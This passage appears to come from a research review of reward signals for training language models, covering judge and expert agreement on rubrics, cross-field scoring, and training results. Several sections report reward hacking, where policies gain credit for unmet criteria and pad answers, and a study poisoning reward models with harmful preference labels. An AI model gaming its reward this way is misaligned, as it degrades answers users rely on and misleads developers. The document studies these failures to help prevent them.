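Some consistent preferences should not become criteria, however. The shoppers shared a strong preference for the stockings on the right, and none of them gave position as a reason, but position has nothing to do with how good stockings are. A preference reward model could learn a similar bias if its data recorded where each answer appeared on the screen, or if the answers in the favored position happened to share some other feature. A taxonomy would include that bias only if someone deliberately wrote it in.

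## How consistently each signal scores across judges, experts and fields

Even a criterion that every expert endorses is useful as a reward only if it gives similar scores whoever applies it. Judges may disagree about whether an answer meets it, and so may experts. Even if everyone gives an answer about warfarin 0.85, that answer may be better or worse than a legal answer that scores 0.85 on its own rubric.

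Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two clinicians each mark a criterion as met in 90% of answers, at random and without reading them. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two clinicians who don't read the answers get a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be 0.5.

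### Judges with the same rubric

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) tested how much a judge's ability matters once it has a rubric. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Lin added a blank answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

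Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges. The ICC for the six judges was 0.92. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation, and six configurations that cost more were no more reliable.

In Lin's study, "rubric" covers both the official answer and any criteria and levels the examiners published. To separate their effects, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the judges regrade the answers to twelve questions.

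| What the judges had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability sharply and raised scores by about 7% of full marks. The spread of scores stayed the same on one mathematics question and one civics question, which a judge could work out without the official answer. It fell to about a third of its earlier size on questions where a judge could only check an answer against the official one.

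Without guidance, the judges' main problem was failing to tell answers apart. Six other questions had no published criteria, and most of those had no official answer either. The ICC on these questions was only 0.47 because the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, even though they differed from one another by about as much as they did on questions with detailed rubrics. A policy learns little from such scores, even when the judges agree closely.

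These results are weaker evidence about expert taxonomies than they may seem. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer, and whatever guidance the judges had, they gave the six writers' essays almost the same marks. The finding about official answers therefore comes from the other nine questions, but developers mostly want taxonomies for questions without official answers. Instance-specific rubrics are also hard to separate from official answers, because a criterion such as "names the bleeding risk" gives away part of the answer. No human marked the papers, so the study measures agreement among models, not whether their marks were right.

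Legal answers show a similar pattern. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models and judges can pick the better answer in 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. Providing a reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%. Having judges first write their own short rubric raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered Opus's by 0.9 and Kimi K2.5's by 8.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics were too generic to capture the legal issues. On drafting tasks, where many different documents could be good, the reference answer made two of the five judges less accurate.

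Reference answers help on this benchmark partly because legal annotators used them to write the rubrics that determined which answer in each pair was better.

Lin's judges also showed no sign of rewarding length itself. Longer answers to a given question tended to score higher, but Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's and averaged almost the same mark. Lin concludes that longer answers to the same question tend to be more complete, and that the judges were rewarding completeness.

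### Criteria that judges apply less consistently

Model judges disagree more on some kinds of criteria than on others. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 expert-written criteria to reports on 65 questions about AI research. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those that called for a list of items or for depth of coverage.

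The judges were therefore least consistent on the criteria closest to expert judgement. Checking that a report names three methods is easier than checking that it weighs them properly. But Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, so one criterion could belong to several types. The result also covers only two judges and one subject.

The judges also differed in leniency. OpenAI's research system scored 0.62 with Sonnet and 0.77 with Gemini on the same criteria. This difference does little harm under GRPO if one judge scores every answer to a prompt, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. Disagreement about particular criteria matters more, since it can change which answer ranks first.

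Extra levels per criterion reduce ties, but they give judges more ways to disagree. In a second test, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini's verdicts with reference labels for 100 synthetic conversations. Gemini matched 87% of the labels on a yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy, but 38% to 58% on four criteria with several levels. On those four, it was within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time. The criteria also measured different qualities, such as helpfulness and naturalness, so the number of levels may not be the only cause of the difference in agreement.

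### Physicians applying HealthBench's criteria

Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, but its data on agreement cover only the 34 "consensus criteria" shared across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of these criteria. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking missing context.

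Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but they marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. If every case had exactly two graders, these figures would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. That range is lower than the 22.5% disagreement rate implies, and presumably uses a different measure.

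Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians grading more harshly than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as inconsistency specific to each case. But their model had no term for the answer being graded, so the 81.8% includes real differences in whether answers met a criterion. A rough calculation from the rate of disagreement suggests that these real differences make up about a quarter of the unexplained variation.

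A benchmark's writers may be able to reduce some disagreement between physicians by adding missing facts to its conversations. When a separate panel of physicians had found that a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. However, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians may find it harder to agree on an answer when they have to guess the patient's circumstances than when the medical question itself is open.

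### What PRBench's 93.9% measures

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies the HealthBench approach to law and finance. 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks, based on their own work or on questions that clients ask them. The legal contributors had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. The writer of each task also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, which a second expert reviewed and edited.

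Each legal criterion belongs to one of eight axes: legal accuracy, application of law to the facts, procedural correctness, handling of uncertainty, practical utility, risk and ethical disclosure, supplemental insight, and following instructions. Finance criteria have seven axes. Criterion writers set each weight by choosing one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole number in that level's range. Essential criteria get 8 to 10 points, optional ones 1 to 3, and the most serious faults −8 to −10.

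Another expert then judged whether each finished criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. These experts approved 93.9% of the criteria. That is good evidence that the criteria belong in the rubrics, but it doesn't show that the rubrics are complete. Clinicians might approve all four warfarin criteria, for example, despite the gap in that rubric.

An experiment by Aich and colleagues supports this point. When they deleted half the criteria from expert-written rubrics and asked a simulated panel how essential the remaining ones were, the average rating hardly changed. A better test of completeness is to ask new experts what a good answer needs before they see the rubric, then check which of their points it covers. Aich and colleagues use a version of this test, but again with simulated experts.

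Akyürek and colleagues separately measured whether experts agree on which criteria an answer meets. Two experts marked the answers of two models on 101 tasks, and their kappa was 0.589. Experts who nearly always accept a criterion as valid may therefore still differ on whether an answer meets it. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.603, and Akyürek and colleagues chose it because it was the cheapest judge that did about as well as an expert.

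### Criteria compared with whole-answer judgements

Other studies asked experts for a single verdict on each answer or pair of answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether whole answers were correct. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better research report in each of 5,651 pairs. A third study, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), used a method closer to a rubric, in which medical experts marked whether an answer stated, contradicted or didn't address a particular claim.

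| What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (PRBench) | not given | 0.59 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (HealthBench) | about 78% | about 0.36 |
| Whether an answer states a medical claim | not given | 0.48 |
| Whether a clinical answer is correct | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Which of two research reports is better | 71.4% | 0.41 |

Breaking a judgement into criteria doesn't reliably make experts agree more. The highest agreement figure in the table is for a verdict on the whole answer and the lowest is for medical criteria, but the studies differ in field and difficulty. Whichever method they use, experts will agree more often when comparing a good answer with a bad one than when comparing two good ones.

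One advantage of rubrics is that a total score averages out some of the mistakes in individual verdicts. In the Redpine evaluation, experts agreed only moderately about single claims, but the ICC for their scores on whole answers was 0.74. Rubrics take more work, however, since an expert applying a typical PRBench rubric makes 16 or 17 decisions. Asking 16 people to choose between two answers would also give a more stable result than asking one. The averaging fails if an expert's overall impression of an answer influences every verdict.

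A judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In the Redpine evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of 0.59 with the experts, compared with 0.48 between experts, though according to the study this doesn't make the judge superior. If each expert gives the correct verdict with probability p and makes independent mistakes, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Experts agreed 71.4% of the time on the research reports, so p would be about 0.83. A perfect judge would then match each expert 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time.

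The research-report study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on its experts' choices. On these assumptions the limit is much higher, so the study's model, which scores 65.7%, has more room to improve than it seems to. But the calculation holds only if there is one correct choice. If the experts have different standards, as in the earlier example where some clinicians prioritise urgency and others completeness, no single model can match them all.

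Agreement also varies by field. On the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. In the Redpine evaluation, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, ranged from 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. A judge that matches experts equally often in two fields may be close to the limit in one and well short of it in the other.

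### The same score in different fields

PRBench's best overall scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, but these scores don't establish which field the models handle better, because a rubric score depends on how demanding the criteria are, how many easy points the rubric offers, and how its writers assign weights. PRBench's lawyers used the extreme weights more often than its finance experts did.

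Suppose that 0.8 is a typical score in both law and medicine, but experts in each field have also graded two reference answers:

| Invented example | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Barely acceptable answer | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Competent professional's answer | 0.95 | 0.70 |

A score of 0.8 is only just acceptable in law, but in medicine it is higher than a competent professional would get. A developer who keeps every answer above 0.8 for further training would therefore hold legal answers to a much lower standard than medical ones, a problem that GRPO avoids.

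The phrasing of criteria can also change a score. HealthBench and PRBench add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets, including negative ones, and divide by the total of the positive weights. For example, if a legal rubric has 10 positive points and a penalty of 5 for relying on a repealed statute, an answer that earns 6 points and avoids the error scores 6/10, or 0.60. If the rubric instead gave 5 points for not relying on a repealed statute, the same answer would score 11/15, or 0.73.

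Akyürek and colleagues remove this difference with a normalised score:

normalised score = (points earned − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

For the rubric with the penalty, this gives (6 + 5)/(10 + 5), which is also 0.73. Akyürek and colleagues use the normalised score to compare axes because some contain many more penalties than others.

Normalising puts every rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't make the standards equal. A blank answer to this legal question would score 5/15, or 0.33, because it avoids the penalised error. It would score 0 on a medical rubric with no penalties. The formula also doesn't adjust for how hard the points are to earn. Another common method is to subtract the average score in each field and divide by the spread. That shows how an answer compares with others in its field, but a mediocre legal answer will look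 good if the others are poor.

Reference answers offer a more meaningful scale. If a barely acceptable answer counts as 0 and a competent one as 1, the score of 0.8 becomes 0.25 in law and 1.33 in medicine. But these scores are comparable only if lawyers and doctors set "barely acceptable" at similar levels, which even experts in one field may find hard. The ten physicians who agreed fairly well on whether clinical answers were correct agreed much less on how difficult the questions were (alpha of 0.21).

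### Reward models outside their usual field

Scores from a preference reward model trained on pairwise comparisons are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A legal answer that scores 5 may therefore not be as good as a medical answer that scores 5, even though the same parameters produced both scores.

A reward model's accuracy can also change between fields. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the Llama-based Skywork model scores 83.8 and the Qwen-based one 77.9. On the Chinese legal pairs in LegalRewardBench, the Qwen version scores higher, at 78.1% to the Llama version's 70.9%. The benchmarks differ in format as well as language, so the size of the Llama version's drop means little, but a developer of Chinese legal models who relied on the general ranking would have chosen the less accurate reward model.

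Accuracy varies within law too. The Qwen version picked the better answer in 84.1% of pairs on legal analysis, 72.6% of those on drafting and 70.6% of those on document understanding.

More legal data didn't easily solve the problem. Huang and colleagues built a Bradley–Terry reward model on Qwen3-8B and trained it on about 39,000 legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. The reward model reached 73.0%, while Qwen3-8B without this training reached 75.7% as a prompted judge and 82.3% when given a reference answer.

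In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), reward models trained on the preferences of scientists in one field learned to predict which of two research ideas those scientists would rate higher for novelty, feasibility or probability. The biology model was right on 62% to 69% of new pairs, depending on which of the three qualities it predicted, and the social science model on 62% to 67%. Preferences in the two fields look about equally predictable, but biologists and social scientists may still have different standards of novelty.

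### Errors that spread between fields

A reward model uses the same parameters for every field, so harmful preferences learned in one field can affect the others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) tested this by giving two Skywork reward models deliberately bad preference data. The data consisted of 1,000 synthetic pairs from either medicine or finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, matched for length and hedging, with the harmful advice marked as preferred.

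In one example, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, which happened during a fever. The sound answer says a medical professional should see the child that day, but the preferred answer says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department after a first brief seizure.

Puri and Prakash then tested the models on new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model. Before the extra training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven fields, including 97% of legal pairs. After training on financial pairs, it did so in 97.3% of pairs from the other seven fields. The financially trained model still scored 79.0 on RewardBench 2, less than 5 points below its original score, so a developer who looked only at that score could miss the change.

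The effect was weaker outside requests for advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medically trained model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs and the financially trained one in 36.9%. The rates were 0% and 3% for questions about historical figures. On RewardBench 2's safety questions, accuracy fell by 6.6 to 11.0 points, but the models still usually preferred the safe answer. The training seems to have taught them to favour a particular kind of bad advice rather than harm in general.

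As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. The model still usually scored sound advice higher, but it scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, including 22% of medical and 13% of legal ones. The average gap between the scores of sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3. The polite answers in the training data tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers in the test were more reassuring, which may explain some of the errors. This could be the more worrying result for developers, because a preference for politeness could easily appear in ordinary data.

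The main experiment is far from ordinary practice, since all 1,000 labels favoured harm. It shows that errors can spread between fields, but not how far errors from a few careless labels would spread. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a policy on the altered reward models, so they don't show that doing so would make the policy's answers harmful.

A mistaken criterion in a medical rubric directly affects only the reward for medical answers, and someone can find and delete it. But if one judge applies the rubrics in every field, its biases can affect the rewards in all of them. A judge that favours reassuring answers might give them too high a score in both medicine and law.

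## What training against each signal does to the answers

A flaw in a reward matters more once a policy trains against it. Most of the tests so far scored existing answers, but training changes the answers the policy writes, so a reward that ranks existing answers well may later have to score very different ones.

### Why a good ranking isn't enough

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. At first, the policy produces each of the two better answers 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward is a weighted sum of true quality (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%). If only the worst answer has that feature, at full strength, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

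Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength λ, so the reward changes the probabilities more when λ is smaller.

| Training | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
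| Light (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Harder (λ = 0.05) | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Hardest (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces the middling answer with the best one. The hardest training earns the highest reward but leaves the policy much worse than at the start. The reward never changed, and someone who checked it on the policy's original answers would have seen the worst answer only once in fifty.

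*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a distribution shift: training moves the policy towards answers that the preference data barely constrain. Rubrics have the same problem, because the people who wrote the criteria and tested the judge hadn't seen the answers the policy would later write.

### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways training on a rubric can go wrong. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something that matters.

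To measure the judge's errors, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three newer models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

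Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

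By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weak judge was for criteria that the panel thought the answers didn't meet. The rise in that share is better evidence of reward hacking than its level, because a policy's answers vary from one check to the next even if it has stopped learning, and a weak judge will wrongly credit some of that variation. Errors also make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements run out.

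Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, confirm that quality suffered. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, even though its medical reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, but more than half of it was useless or harmful. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise in wrong credits, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

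Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were almost the same for both.

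A judge could wrongly credit an answer with meeting the stricter warfarin criterion, "tells the patient not to take ibuprofen until they have spoken to the prescriber". The answer might mention the prescriber without telling the patient to wait, describe the danger so vividly that the judge infers the instruction, or recommend caution with painkillers in general. Maloo advises treating a point and its reason as one criterion. This makes rubrics harder to satisfy with empty statements, but judges often credit a criterion with several parts when the answer contains only one of them.

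The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field by macro-F1, where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These figures support treating GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge but give little reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the wrong credits in the strong judge's runs may be the panel's mistakes, although requiring all three members to reject a criterion reduces that risk.

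The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

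In this test, the untrained model earned 75% of the available medical reward from the panel when it could read the rubric. The weak-judge policy, which couldn't read it, never earned more than 38% at any tested checkpoint. Writing the required content was evidently easier than guessing what the rubric would require. This helps explain what the policies were learning, since an answer can match more of a hidden rubric by including more of everything.

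### Criteria that are met in worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions from the rubric by having the panel compare the untrained model with the policy trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics, on these prompts and on HealthBench.

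| Quality | Original prompts: before training | After | HealthBench: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

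These raters were language models, not experts, and their instructions were less open than the term "rubric-free" suggests. The prompt listed the five qualities in the table, with instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained policy's answers nearly matched that description of a long list with errors. The comparison is therefore between detailed content lists and a short general rubric that includes accuracy and conciseness. The policy got worse by standards that its training reward largely left out, but doctors might weigh completeness against length differently.

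The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading (presence criteria), carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content (absence criteria) carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

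Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, it tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion that were false didn't rise. The answers may therefore contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. These are correlations from single training runs. The paper leaves a more direct test, changing the balance of criteria and retraining, for later work.

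Overall quality fell by only 0.23 points on HealthBench, which puts less weight on presence criteria (76.1%). HealthBench also differs in that physicians wrote its rubrics, while a language-model pipeline generated those in RubricHub, the collection used in the main experiment. The HealthBench result comes from testing the same trained policy on different prompts, so it doesn't show what training on physicians' rubrics would have done.

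### Trading one criterion for another

Even a complete list of criteria can reward the wrong answer if a policy can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. On the warfarin rubric, an answer that omits the bleeding risk (5 points) but meets every other criterion scores 8/13. An answer that names the bleeding risk and the warning signs (2 points) but omits the alternative and the referral (3 points each) scores 7/13. The first answer scores higher even though it never explains why the combination is dangerous, which is the criterion with the largest weight.

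Raising its weight to 7 would reverse this ranking. But a longer rubric has many more small items that the policy can earn points for, and some are very easy. For example, reminding a patient to drink water takes no clinical reasoning, unlike deciding whether they need an ambulance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this compensation causes much of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues attributed to omissions. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts. A language model then scored each policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is based on the criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness on the consensus criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

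| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on a weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the resulting policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because the policy with the lower limit wrote answers that were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate.

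In ProRubric, the paper's proposed remedy, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. The model also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

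Grouping criteria changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on each one. Suppose the policy lists the warning signs in 90% of its answers and names the bleeding risk in 20%, and the two are independent. Under the weighted sum, raising the warning-sign rate by ten percentage points adds 2/13 × 0.1, or 0.015, to the average reward, and the same increase for the bleeding risk adds 0.038. If the two criteria instead form a group worth 7 points, earned only when both are met, the gain from warning signs falls to 7/13 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.011, and the gain from the bleeding risk rises to 7/13 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.048.

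That group would also correct the earlier ranking. If the alternative and the referral form the other group, the answer that omits the bleeding risk scores 6/13 and the one that mentions it scores 7/13. But if the bleeding risk is grouped with the referral, and the alternative with the warning signs, the answer that omits the risk scores 5/13 and the one that mentions it scores 0. Choosing the groups is therefore a clinical judgement, which ProRubric leaves to a language model.

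The paper also shows how to find bad incentives before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. With the weighted sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Changing how the criteria combine recovered only part of the loss. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the unaltered criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Most of the loss remains, so omissions may well be responsible for some of it. ProRubric also still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and the model trained with it gives answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. In a separate set of runs, the ProRubric model still scored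 50.3 on appropriateness after 50 steps but ended at 35.3, so ProRubric slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

In medicine, simpler methods did as well as ProRubric or better. Implicit aggregation, where the judge gives one overall score, matched it. Training the model to imitate the example answers supplied with RubricHub raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and gave about the same overall HealthBench score as ProRubric. In science, however, training by imitation lowered the model's GPQA-Diamond score by 5 points, while training with ProRubric raised it by almost 3.

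Training on a weighted sum reduced appropriateness in medicine, reduced it less in science and dialogue, and raised it in creative and other writing. When two model judges compared the science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and the other in 1%. The verdict of a single judge without a rubric may therefore depend more on the choice of judge than on the answers.

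### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all the answers to a prompt in that step, so GRPO can still compare them. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then earns credit only in steps that keep that criterion.

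In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was used to check progress on other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the score Sonnet gave the model on HealthBench's hard questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

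The table gives Sonnet's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Raising dropout to 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too few qualities remained in the reward. A method that gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ scored even lower, at 27.0.

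Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because at least one copy often remains. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The medical gains are less certain than the scientific ones. Almost every result comes from a single training run, but the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half its criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 in one run, above the 23.2 from the single run with the full rubric, but only 23.1 in the other. The comparison between grouped and individual dropout is just as unstable for this policy. Grouped dropout did worse in the earlier pair of runs and better in the later pair.

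Dropout also had little effect on the best score that the 8-billion-parameter medical policy reached. A developer who can run occasional checks with a strong judge could get a similar result by stopping training when the score peaks. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion. For example, no subset of the four warfarin criteria rewards an answer for putting the urgent instruction first.

All three studies of rubric training used RubricHub, so they are weak evidence about expert-written lists. Yang and colleagues print one of its medical rubrics, for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the condition. Few clinicians would ask for any of these, but a policy trained on this rubric would be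 rewarded for providing them.

### Overoptimising a preference reward model

Researchers first measured this same rise and fall in preference reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the fixed model's score rose and then fell.

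Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved by K, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Early in training, the true reward grows roughly with the square root of K. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias explain this as a selection problem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers is about σ√(2 ln N) above average when N is large. Always picking the best of N gives a K of roughly ln N, so the gain is about σ√(2K).

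The number of comparisons sets a ceiling on that gain. M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, and in this simplified model they contain no information about any other answer. However far the policy moves, its gain can't exceed about σ√(2 ln 2M). For 600 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.8σ, and for 300,000 it is 5.2σ. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises it by only 37%. (The full formula also allows for compared answers that are irrelevant to the prompt.)

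Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained much smaller reward models on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the largest true gain. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for diminishing returns than for this exact formula.

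The main tests selected among existing answers, and a check that reweighted those answers gave similar results. Neither trained a policy, and no people judged the results. The experiment also added comparisons without looking for especially informative ones. Curation helped the Skywork models far more than volume did, so a developer who chooses data carefully may do better than this curve suggests.

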